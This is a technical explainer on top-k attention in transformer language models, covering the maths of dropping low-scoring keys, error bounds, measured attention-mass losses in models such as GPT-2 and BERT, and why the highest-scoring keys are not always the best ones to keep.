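# Top-k attention in transformers: what changes inside a language model when each query keeps only its k highest-scoring keys

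## How attention works and what the top-k rule does to it

Attention is the operation that carries information from one part of a text to another in a transformer language model. In an ordinary transformer, each position in the text receives information from every earlier position, weighted by attention, though most of the weights are tiny. Under the top-k rule, each position receives information only from the k positions that score highest for it, where k is a number fixed in advance, such as 16 or 2,048. Engineers adopted the rule mainly to save memory and time, but it can also be used to study a model. If the predictions hardly change when each position uses only its 16 highest-scoring positions, that is some evidence about which connections the model was using.

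### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and at the end the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the changing vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier layers.

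A transformer layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part applies the same computation to each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. If a prediction late in a paragraph depends on a name near its beginning, attention carried the name there, in one step or several. Limiting attention therefore restricts the only way information can move between positions.

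An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with eight heads in each attention layer. Llama-3-8B, a more recent open model, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own smaller matrix and adding each product to the residual stream. Restricting one head therefore changes one term of a sum and doesn't affect the other heads in that layer.

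### One head in formulas

For a given position t, an attention head multiplies the vector at t by a learned matrix to produce a query, q. It uses two other learned matrices to produce a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the vector at each position i. (The k in "top-k" is a count, unrelated to the key vectors kᵢ.) The query and keys determine how much each position counts, and the values are the content that the head moves to t.

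The score of position i is the scaled dot product of the query and the key:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

Here d is the number of components in the query, 64 in the original model. The division offsets the growth of dot products with d. If the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and very large scores put nearly all the weight on one position, which makes training difficult. Scaling changes how concentrated the weights are but not the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect which keys score highest.

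The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights of one query sum to one, and none of them is ever exactly zero, which is why ordinary attention goes by the name of dense attention. The head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

z = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

A last learned matrix brings z to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at position t.

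In a model that predicts text from left to right, a position must not use information from later positions, so both sums run only over positions 1 to t. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get no weight. Most versions of top-k attention exclude keys in the same way.

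Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions an attention head reads from is separable from what it reads there. The attention weights determine the positions, and the matrices that produce and transform the values determine what the head reads from them. Top-k attention changes only the attention weights, leaving the learned matrices and the values that reach the head unchanged.

### The top-k restriction

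For one query in one head, the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the scores of all visible positions, as in dense attention.
2. Rank them and keep the k highest. These positions form the retained set, S.
3. Mask all the others, so that their weight is zero.
4. Either rescale the surviving weights so that they sum to one again, or leave them as they were.
5. Sum the value vectors of the retained set, using the surviving weights.

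The model selects keys separately for each query in every head of every layer. Because the softmax preserves order, the keys with the k highest scores also have the k largest attention weights. A top-k rule also needs a way to handle ties. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) uses a rule that favors the earlier position. *Explicit Sparse Transformer* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses a mask that keeps every score at least as high as the k-th largest, so a tie can leave more than k positions.

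Suppose a row has four positions and the exponentials of their scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials add up to 10, so the dense weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 2, the top-k rule keeps only the first two positions.

| Position | exp(score) | Dense weight | k = 2, not rescaled | k = 2, rescaled | k = 1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
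| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving the survivors alone is deletion; rescaling them is renormalisation. The discarded mass, the total dense weight of the removed positions, is 0.3 in both cases with k = 2. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, writes the renormalised result as

z_S = (Σ aᵢvᵢ) / A

where the sum runs over the retained set and A, the retained mass, is the sum of the same aᵢ: here 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The deleted version is the numerator alone. For the same retained set, then, the two results point in the same direction and differ only in length, by the factor A. Both keep the ratio of the two surviving weights at 4 to 3. How far either lands from the dense result depends on the values that went missing as well as on their weights.

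Renormalisation needs no extra step in code. Setting the discarded scores to minus infinity before the softmax leaves only the kept keys in the denominator, which gives the weights 4/7 and 3/7 directly. Deletion takes more work because its weights keep the full denominator of 10, so the head must compute the dense softmax before zeroing the discarded weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba by Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), gives a softmax over the selected keys alone as the common case in sparse attention. Mudarisov and colleagues use deletion for their main experiments because they want to measure what the removed positions contributed, and they use renormalisation as a comparison. They find that the choice can substantially change how many positions a model needs, so a value of k from one kind of experiment does not transfer to the other.

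When k equals the number n of visible positions, nothing is dropped, the retained mass is 1, and both versions are identical to dense attention. This happens at the start of every text, whatever k is. With k = 64, for example, the first 64 positions still attend to every position visible to them. When k = 1, renormalisation gives the top position a weight of 1, however small its lead, and the head copies that position's value vector. In the example row, where the top position held 40 per cent of the attention, the head outputs v₁ with renormalisation and 0.4v₁ with deletion.

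The limit k applies to each head separately for each query, so the model as a whole can use information from more than k tokens. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads across its layers, and with k = 10 each head keeps its own ten positions for each query. The vectors at those positions also already hold information that earlier layers collected from other positions.

### Rules with similar names

Top-k attention is one form of sparse attention, and many other forms do not rank keys. Tan and colleagues describe methods with fixed patterns, such as a sliding window over the most recent tokens, or StreamingLLM, which keeps a few tokens from the very beginning together with a recent window. These methods select tokens by position, whereas top-k attention selects them by how well their keys match the query, so it can keep a token from thousands of positions back and drop the previous word. Top-p masking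 is more similar to top-k, but it fixes the share of attention to keep and lets the number of positions vary. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) combines the two.

The term "top-k" is also used for selecting things other than keys. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, apply "top-k sparsification" to whole heads. They keep the k heads whose attention is most concentrated and set the output of the others to zero. The remaining heads can still attend to every position they could before. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, select among the activations in each position's vector, keeping the 64 largest out of 1,024 or 2,048 in most layers. They do not limit how many keys each query can attend to. Top-k sampling is applied after the model has computed its next-token probabilities, and restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens.

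Top-k attention also differs from weight sparsity. In a model with sparse weights, most of the learned parameters are zero, and the same ones are zero for every text. Top-k attention can leave all the parameters in place and set entries of the attention pattern to zero, with the choice of entries depending on the query.

### Finished models and models trained under the rule

Researchers apply the top-k rule in two different situations. In the first, they take a model trained with dense attention and apply the rule only when it runs, with no further training. Mudarisov and colleagues do this to nine trained models, at every query, head and layer. The parameters stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the rule. Such an experiment can measure faithfulness, meaning how closely the restricted model reproduces the dense model's outputs. Tan and colleagues see a weakness in such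 methods when the goal is a useful model, because removing connections and changing which scores the softmax normalises over can disturb a computation learned under dense attention.

The top-k rule can also apply to only part of a run. In its largest experiments, with contexts of a million tokens, *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) used dense attention to process the context and applied top-k only while the model generated the answer. The context's keys and values were therefore computed without the restriction. This is a milder test than restricting every query, even at the same k.

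In the second situation, the top-k rule applies during training, so the model can learn to work within the limit. Gradients reach the head's scores only through the retained positions. A low final loss shows that k positions per query are enough for some solution. It is not evidence that a dense model solves the task the same way, since the two models have different parameters and may work differently. In an intermediate case, developers start with a dense model and continue training it under the rule. This changes the parameters, so a comparison with the original model is one of task performance.

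### From memory saving to production

*Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* (Gupta, Dar and colleagues, 2021) is usually credited with top-k attention as a drop-in replacement for dense attention. Zhao and colleagues had already trained translation models with the same operation in 2019, typically with k around 8, because they thought dense attention spread too much weight over irrelevant words. On English-to-German translation, their model scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 29.1 for their dense baseline.

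Gupta and colleagues wanted to approximate dense attention in existing models while using less memory. For a text of n tokens, each head's scores fill an n-by-n table. They processed the queries in chunks and stored only the k highest scores for each query. On their hardware, a single dense attention layer could not handle more than about 10,000 tokens, while the version with k = 128 ran on 65,000. The method still computed every score before discarding most of them, so running time still grew with the square of the length.

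The paper's evidence that trained models can use top-k attention without retraining and lose little accuracy is narrower than its reputation suggests. It comes from one question-answering dataset and one model, BERT-large, which reads text in both directions. With k = 16, about 4 per cent of the input length, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 86.9 to 86.2 per cent. The paper's much larger test without retraining, on an 11-billion-parameter model and twelve datasets, applied top-k to the feed-forward layers. The "keys" in those layers are learned parameters and no information passes between positions, so the results don't show how top-k affects attention between tokens.

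Production models have since adopted this kind of selection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large open model that picks 2,048 tokens for each query, after continued training under the rule. Tan and colleagues list the GLM-5 series among the models that use the same mechanism. These systems depart from the plain rule in ways that affect what k means. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small separate scorer called the "lightning indexer" ranks the tokens, and all the heads in a layer share the set it picks. The successor described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first compresses groups of tokens into single entries, then selects k of those entries and adds a short window of recent tokens.

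Other designs select whole blocks of neighbouring tokens. According to *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026), a wide range of published block selectors amount to a top-k rule over block scores, though they compute the scores differently. Some also keep certain blocks regardless of rank. An early version of the method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) always included the first block and a window around the query, but the final version guarantees only the incomplete block that contains the query. In *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026), k does not count the query's own block, which the model always reads up to the query. With k = 16 and blocks of 64 tokens, a query therefore gets 1,024 earlier tokens plus up to 64 from its own block, compared with 16 tokens under the plain top-k rule.

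## What one head loses when keys are removed

Removing keys changes a query's attention weights and the weighted sum of values that the head computes from them. The size of the change in the weights depends only on the discarded mass, which is the total attention weight the removed keys had. The change in the weighted sum also depends on the values at the removed positions, so discarding the same mass can seriously damage the output of one head without affecting that of another.

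### Discarded mass as a distance between weights

M is the retained mass (A in the earlier formula), and the discarded mass is 1 − M. In the example row, with dense weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and k = 2, M is 0.7 and the discarded mass is 0.3.

A common way to compare two probability distributions is their total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For attention, it is the most by which the two sets of weights can differ in the total they give to any group of positions. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove that the distance between the dense weights and the rescaled top-k weights is exactly the discarded mass. The proof is short:

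1. A removed position goes from weight aᵢ to zero. Over all removed positions, these differences add up to 1 − M.
2. A kept position goes from aᵢ to aᵢ/M, which is larger. The kept weights added up to M before and add up to 1 afterwards, so these differences also come to 1 − M.
3. The total is 2(1 − M), and half of it is 1 − M.

In the example row, the two removed weights fall by 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.3, and the two kept weights rise by 0.171 and 0.129, also a total of 0.3.

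Deletion leaves the kept weights unchanged, so the absolute differences add up to 0.3, compared with 0.6 under renormalisation. Deletion therefore always changes the weights less than renormalisation does, but the remaining weights no longer sum to 1.

A second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution. At every kept position the ratio of the rescaled weight to the dense weight is the same, 1/M, so the average is simply

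KL(rescaled ‖ dense) = ln(1/M) = −ln M

It follows that M = exp(−KL), and hence

TV = 1 − exp(−KL)

For the example row, KL is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 1 − exp(−0.357) recovers the TV of 0.3. For two arbitrary distributions, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that TV is at most √(KL/2), which would be 0.42 here. The two measures are almost equal when little mass is discarded. For example, a discarded mass of 0.01 gives a TV of 0.01 and a KL of 0.01005. The order of the two distributions matters because KL(dense ‖ rescaled) is infinite as soon as one position is removed, since that position has some weight in the dense distribution and none in the rescaled one.

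The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, derive a closed form for it. At a kept position, the average is (1 + M)/2 times the rescaled weight, and at a removed position it is half the dense weight. The ratios are again constant within each group, and with α for the discarded mass the sum reduces to

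JS = ln 2 + ((1 − α)/2) ln(1 − α) − ((2 − α)/2) ln(2 − α)

For α = 0.3 this is 0.693 − 0.125 − 0.451, or about 0.117 nats, on a scale from 0 to ln 2 = 0.693. Fan and Tan checked the formula against direct calculation on about 270,000 attention rows from GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The largest discrepancy was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error.

For a single query, then, TV, KL and JS are equivalent measures of the discarded attention mass. The derivations don't depend on which keys the head keeps, so the identities also hold for a window or a random set. Top-k is special only in that no other set of k keys discards less mass.

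Finding the discarded mass exactly takes every score. Tzachristas and colleagues also derive an upper limit from the gap Δ between the k-th highest score and the next one:

1 − M ≤ 1 / (1 + (k/(n − k)) exp(Δ))

A wide enough gap between the scores of the last kept key and the first dropped one therefore guarantees a small loss, but the gap has to be very large. With 10,000 keys and k = 32, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.0001 takes a gap of about 15, which means that the last kept key has more than three million times the weight of the first dropped one. In BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, Tzachristas and colleagues found average gaps below 0.1 at k = 16 for inputs of 128 to 512 tokens. No query had a gap wide enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent.

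### From weights to outputs

To see what happens to the head's output, split the values into two groups. Let μ_kept be the mean of the kept values, weighted by their attention, and μ_dropped the same for the dropped values. The dense output is a mixture of the two:

z = M μ_kept + (1 − M) μ_dropped

Deletion leaves the first term, M μ_kept. Renormalisation divides that by M and leaves μ_kept. Subtracting each from the dense output gives the exact errors:

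deletion error = (1 − M) μ_dropped

renormalisation error = (1 − M) (μ_dropped − μ_kept)

If a head drops keys and leaves the other weights unchanged, the size of the error in its output is the discarded attention mass times the length of the attention-weighted mean of the dropped keys' value vectors. If the remaining weights are renormalised to sum to one, the error is the discarded mass times the distance between that mean and the same mean for the kept keys. *SpargeAttention2* splits the error after renormalisation into the missing contribution of the dropped keys and the effect of the extra weight on the kept ones. The extra weight can cancel the missing contribution or add to the error.

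Suppose that each value in the example row is a single number.

| Values at positions 1 to 4 | Dense output | Deletion | Renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

When all values are equal, renormalisation is exact and deletion loses 30 per cent of the output. When the dropped values are zero, deletion is exact and renormalisation gives 1 instead of 0.7. Both are off by the same amount in the third row, and in the last row renormalisation is off by 0.6, twice as much as deletion. Each method gives the same output in all four rows because neither uses the dropped values, and the discarded mass is always 0.3.

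Deletion comes closer than renormalisation to the full attention output whenever the dropped mean is nearer to zero than to the kept mean. Renormalisation therefore tends to work better for a head that averages similar content over many positions, and deletion for a head whose low-weight positions have values near zero. A model contains both kinds of head, so the formulas alone don't show which method is better for the model as a whole.

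If no value vector is longer than C, the means of the kept and dropped values are at most 2C apart, so the renormalisation error is at most 2C(1 − M). The deletion error is at most C(1 − M). Tzachristas and colleagues tighten the renormalisation limit by replacing 2C with the largest distance between any kept value and any dropped one. In the second row of the table, the looser limit is 0.6 and the tighter one is 0.3, which equals the actual error. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) uses a similar limit, based on the largest distance between any two values, for a language model that keeps whole pages of its context.

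The error is the discarded mass multiplied by the distance between the means of the kept and dropped values, so discarding less mass does not always reduce it. Nordenram and Dittmann (2026), in *ClusterAttention*, point out that if similar keys tend to have similar values, selecting the highest-scoring keys also selects similar values, which pushes the two means apart. In an image model and a model for tabular data, they found that random groups of keys could give a smaller error than groups designed to capture more attention mass.

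Mass can still be a good guide in practice. *COBS* (Tian, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing blocks of keys by their mass is optimal only under a simplification that ignores how the blocks' values differ. On retrieval tests with 32,000 tokens of context, a model that chose blocks by their exact mass scored 0.901, against 0.904 for dense attention. A version that estimated each block's importance from a summary scored 0.300. The large drop in these tests came from estimating the mass badly, since ignoring the values lowered the score by only 0.003.

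### Putting back an estimate of the missing part

Deletion treats the dropped mean as zero, and renormalisation treats it as equal to the kept mean. Both are guesses, and better ones are available. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, use the plain, unweighted average of the dropped values, ū:

estimated output = M μ_kept + (1 − M) ū

This takes no separate pass over the dropped values, since their sum is the sum of all values minus the sum of the kept ones. The estimate is exact in all four rows of the table above because the dropped values in each row are equal. With values of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the dense output is 0.9. The estimate gives 0.85, deletion gives 0.7 and renormalisation gives 1. The estimate is slightly off because it treats the third and fourth positions alike, although the third has twice the weight of the fourth.

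Salishev and colleagues prove that no other estimate from the same information has a smaller expected squared error, provided that the dropped scores are exchangeable, meaning that the kept keys and all the values give no indication of which dropped keys scored higher. Under the same condition, renormalisation gives systematically wrong weights whenever any keys are dropped.

The estimate was tested on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 128-token passages and no retraining. The loss in the table is the average negative log-probability of the next token, in nats. With dense attention, it was 4.550.

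| k | Average discarded mass | Rise in loss, renormalisation | Rise in loss, with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.062 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 2.089 | 0.631 |

At k = 8 the estimate removed three quarters of the damage. Much of what this model lost under renormalisation was therefore roughly the average of the dropped values, rather than the content of particular dropped positions. For every k up to 8, the estimate with k keys also did better than renormalisation with 2k keys.

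The estimate needs the exact retained mass, which depends on every score, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for saving computation. A variant that needs less computation uses a constant for every query in a layer, the layer's average discarded mass measured in advance. In an image classifier with k = 8, the constant gave accuracy 73.8 percentage points higher than renormalisation. In a model that enlarges images, it did worse than renormalisation from k = 16 upwards because the discarded mass varied widely between queries, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 around a mean of 0.57. The best estimate for each head was not always the best for the whole model, since the constant did better than the exact mass in the classifier at k = 4 and below.

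Other methods approximate the dropped keys' contribution in more detail. Nordenram and Dittmann divide the keys into groups and represent each unselected group by its mean key and mean value, which leaves two errors. First, the group gets too little weight, because the exponential of an average score is lower than the average of the exponentials. Second, the mean value may be inaccurate, because the keys with more weight may have different values from the rest of the group. In limited tests on the image model, the second error was about ten times the first. *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* (2026) instead draws a random sample of the dropped keys, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the number drawn.

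Image and video generators refine the same picture over many steps, so they can also correct the output using results from earlier steps. *dit.xpu* (2026) multiplies the output by the retained mass, which undoes the renormalisation, then adds the dropped keys' contribution as computed at an earlier step. *MC-Sparse* (2026) similarly reuses the whole difference between the dense and sparse outputs. *Partition the Support, Reconstruct the Residual* (2026) fits a linear correction that uses the sparse outputs to predict this difference.

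### How many keys a given loss requires

The smallest k that keeps the discarded mass below a tolerance ε depends on how unequal the scores are. Tzachristas and colleagues calculate it for an idealised head whose scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

1. The softmax weights each key by exp(s). Multiplying a normal curve by exp(s) and rescaling gives another normal curve with the same spread, but with its centre moved from μ to μ + σ². Most keys score near μ, while most of the attention mass belongs to keys that score near μ + σ².
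2. To discard a share ε of the mass, place the cut-off so that a share ε of the second curve lies below it. That point is t = μ + σ² + σΦ⁻¹(ε), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For ε = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −1.645.
3. The fraction of keys to keep is the part of the first curve that lies above t:

k/n ≈ 1 − Φ(σ + Φ⁻¹(ε))

With a tolerance of 5 per cent and a spread of 2, the cut-off lies 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 standard deviations above the mean score, and about 36 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point. With a spread of 4, the cut-off is at 2.355 standard deviations, and the head needs only about 0.9 per cent of its keys. In a row of 1,024 keys, that means keeping about 370 keys at the smaller spread and nine or ten at the larger. Doubling the spread has such a large effect because the weights are exponential in the scores. A key one standard deviation above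 the mean has about 7 times the weight of a key with the mean score when the spread is 2, and about 55 times when it is 4.

The mean score and the number of keys both drop out of the formula. The required k is therefore a fixed fraction of the context, and a fixed k discards more mass as the text grows. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that the fraction also approaches a constant for scores that aren't normally distributed, as long as the scores are independent, their distribution stays the same as the text gets longer, and the average of exp(s) is finite.

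The rule is an approximation for long rows, and it becomes unreliable when the spread is large. In simulations by Tzachristas and colleagues with 10,000 keys and a tolerance of 1 per cent, it was almost exact at a spread of 2, where it gave 6,280 keys. At a spread of 3 it gave 2,503, about 3 per cent below the simulated average of 2,585. The error arises because the rule's first step puts the centre of the attention mass σ standard deviations above the mean score, but the highest of n normal draws lies only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* takes this limit from statistical physics. The limit is about 3.7 for 1,024 keys and passes 4 only at about 3,000 keys. At a spread of 4, the rule therefore places most of the mass where a row of 1,024 keys has hardly any keys, so the figure of nine or ten is doubtful.

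Beyond the limit, a few top scores determine how the weight is divided, and rows differ greatly from one another. The change is gradual. In simulations of the same softmax with 16 to 256 keys, *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) found that the weight was spread over the equivalent of three to six keys at the limit and about two at twice the limit.

### Where real attention departs from the model

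Real heads violate the assumptions that scores are independent and share one normal distribution. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention a language model gave to distracting sentences, and found that it depended on a sentence's position regardless of content. A single position is often an outlier. When *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) compared a Llama model's scores with a normal distribution, it excluded the first token as an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but contributes little content.

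Evidence on the shape of the score distribution is mixed. Tzachristas and colleagues report that real attention has heavier tails than the normal model, meaning more extreme scores. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) found scores that were not exactly normal but had light tails, though in a model trained with the paper's own thresholded form of attention.

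A larger problem is that heads in the same model spread their attention differently. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) sorts heads into three types, by whether most of their attention falls on the first tokens, on a few other columns of the attention matrix, or across many positions. Heads of the first type are common in the Llama family, while Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have more of the third. In BERT-base, with 128 tokens and a tolerance of 1 per cent, Tzachristas and colleagues found that one head needed 123 keys on average and another needed 1.1.

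Their averages over all heads of BERT-base roughly fit the rule. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, the average k was 60 for 128 tokens (47 per cent of the keys), 108 for 256 (42 per cent) and 206 for 512 (40 per cent). The fraction is fairly stable, as the rule requires, but declines slowly as the input gets longer. With k fixed at 16, the average discarded mass rose from 0.16 at 128 tokens to 0.26 at 512.

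The rule fits the effect of the tolerance less well. A spread of about 2.6 reproduces the 40 per cent at 512 tokens. With that spread, the rule gives 18 per cent of the keys at a tolerance of 5 per cent, compared with a measured 24 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, it gives 70 per cent, compared with a measured 59 per cent. A mixture of very flat and very peaked heads would produce this pattern, because the flat heads need nearly all their keys at any tolerance and the peaked heads need few.

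### Discarded mass in GPT-2

Fan and Tan measured how much attention mass GPT-2 loses under different ways of choosing keys. For each text length they averaged over 1,152 attention rows, from 144 heads and eight texts. These are the results at 1,024 tokens with 32 keys kept.

| Selection | Discarded mass | JS (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| Sliding window | 0.63 | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.647 |

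A random 32 of the 1,024 keys should hold about 3 per cent of the attention mass, as they do here, because a random set's share of the mass equals its share of the keys on average. The top 32 keys hold 80 per cent, so attention in GPT-2 is highly concentrated. The window of nearest tokens holds 37 per cent, so much of the attention goes to tokens further away.

Rows differ widely in how much attention mass they lose, which the averages don't show. If every row lost exactly 0.63 of its mass, the JS would be 0.294, but the measured average for the window is 0.345. JS rises faster as more mass is discarded, so uneven losses give a higher average than equal ones. BERT-base is similarly uneven under top-k. At 512 tokens with 16 keys kept, queries lost 0.26 of their mass on average, but 5 per cent lost about 0.8 or more.

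GPT-2 also departs from the fixed-fraction rule as the text grows. Fan and Tan set k to the square root of the length, which gives 8 keys for 64 tokens and 32 for 1,024. The share of keys kept fell from 12.5 to 3.1 per cent, but the discarded mass rose only from 0.166 to 0.202. The Gaussian rule, fitted to the spread in the shorter texts, predicts a loss near 0.4 at the longer length. BERT-base needed a nearly constant fraction, but the two results need not conflict. To lose no more than 1 per cent of its attention mass, a head must keep many weak keys, and their number grows with the text. Whether the loss stays within 20 per cent depends mainly on the few strongest keys.

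## Why the k highest-scoring keys may not be the best k to keep

Top-k minimises the discarded attention mass, but not necessarily the error in the head's output. Whether it keeps the "most important" keys therefore depends on the definition of importance, and the literature contains at least four.

### Four meanings of importance

One measure of a key's importance is its attention weight, aᵢ, which top-k uses. Another is the size of its weighted value vector, aᵢ‖vᵢ‖, where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that BERT often gives high attention weight to the marker that separates sentences, although the marker's weighted vector is small. *KVCompose* (2025) measured value vectors whose lengths differed by a factor of up to about 100 between tokens. To account for such differences, *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*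 (2024) ranks tokens by attention multiplied by the length of the value vector.

Long vectors can also cancel each other if they point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by giving each key a share of the head's output z:

shareᵢ = aᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ / ‖z‖) cos θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the angle between the key's value and the output. The shares sum to one, like attention weights, but a key has a negative share if its value points away from the output. In a test that removed tokens from four language models in order of importance, raw attention weight was the least reliable of four measures of importance.

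The third meaning is the effect of removing one key while keeping all the others. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, use an exact formula for this. If the head renormalises the remaining weights, removing key j moves the output by

aⱼ (z − vⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

A key whose value equals the head's output has no effect by this measure, even if it holds 60 per cent of the attention, because the other keys already average to the same value. By the previous formula, that key would contribute 60 per cent of the output. Without renormalisation, removing key j changes the output by exactly aⱼvⱼ, so the second and third meanings are the same.

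The fourth meaning is membership in the set of k keys that changes the output least when the head keeps only those keys. *CriticalKV* (2025) defines the selection problem this way for cache eviction, in which a system permanently drops the stored keys and values of some tokens to save memory. Unlike the other three, this property can't be determined for one key at a time.

### A head with four keys

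Mirzanejad constructs a head in which the best pair of keys is not the pair with the largest individual effects. The head's values are single numbers, and its dense output is 2.15. A simple formula replaces the rest of the model and gives the first of two possible next tokens probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.8h)) when the head outputs h. The table shows the KL divergence between the dense next-token probabilities and those after removing one position and renormalising.

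| Position | Weight | Value | Weighted value | Output without it | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.688 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 2.611 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.438 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 1.600 | 0.0137 |

With k = 2, ranking by individual effect and ranking by weighted value both keep positions 1 and 4. Ranking by attention weight puts position 4 first and positions 1 and 3 in a tie for second, so it also keeps 1 and 4 if ties go to the earlier position. The next table lists all six possible pairs from best to worst.

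| Kept | Retained mass | Output | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 | 2.214 | 0.00013 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 2.000 | 0.00080 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.6 | 1.917 | 0.00203 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 2.500 | 0.00328 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.7 | 3.071 | 0.01721 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.000 | 0.59343 |

Keeping positions 1 and 4 is the second-worst choice, with a KL divergence 133 times that of keeping positions 3 and 4. Both pairs retain the same attention mass, so the difference comes entirely from the values. Keeping positions 1 and 2 retains less than half as much mass but still gives a lower KL divergence than keeping 1 and 4.

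A formula from Shi and Gu (2026), in *Trust the Mass*, explains the result. For a kept set S with retained mass M and renormalised output z_S,

z_S − z = (1/M) Σ aᵢ(vᵢ − z)

where the sum runs over the kept keys. Each term is the pull of one key, the amount by which it draws the weighted average away from the dense output. Over all keys the pulls cancel exactly. In the example they are +0.37, −0.415, −0.23 and +0.275. Positions 1 and 4 both pull upwards, giving an error of 0.645/0.7 = 0.92. Positions 3 and 4 pull in opposite directions, giving 0.045/0.7 = 0.06. A good set is one whose pulls nearly cancel, and the effect of removing a single key reflects the size of its pull but not whether another kept key offsets it.

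The result also depends on whether the retained weights are renormalised. Without renormalisation, keeping positions 1 and 4 gives 0.8 + 1.35 = 2.15, which is exactly the dense output because the weighted values of the other two positions cancel. Renormalising divides this by the retained mass of 0.7 and gives 3.071.

### Why scoring keys one by one is not enough

The value of a key depends on which other keys the head keeps. If a head replaces kept key i with key j, its output changes by

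(aⱼ(vⱼ − z_S) − aᵢ(vᵢ − z_S)) / (M − aᵢ + aⱼ)

Mirzanejad calls this the exchange identity. In the example, replacing position 1 with position 3 changes the output by (0.2 × (1 − 3.071) − 0.2 × (4 − 3.071))/0.7 = −0.857, from 3.071 to 2.214. The formula includes the current output z_S and the retained mass M, which both depend on the whole kept set, so the same exchange could help one set and harm another.

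Which of two keys is better to keep can depend on which other keys are kept. For example, if four keys have equal weights and values of −2, 2, 1 and −1, the dense output is 0. If the head already keeps −2, adding 1 gives an output of −0.5 and adding −1 gives −1.5, so 1 is the better choice. If it already keeps 2, adding 1 gives 1.5 and adding −1 gives 0.5, so −1 is better. Adding keys with value 0 to the kept set extends the example to any larger k. A score assigned to each key without regard to the other kept keys can't reproduce both preferences.

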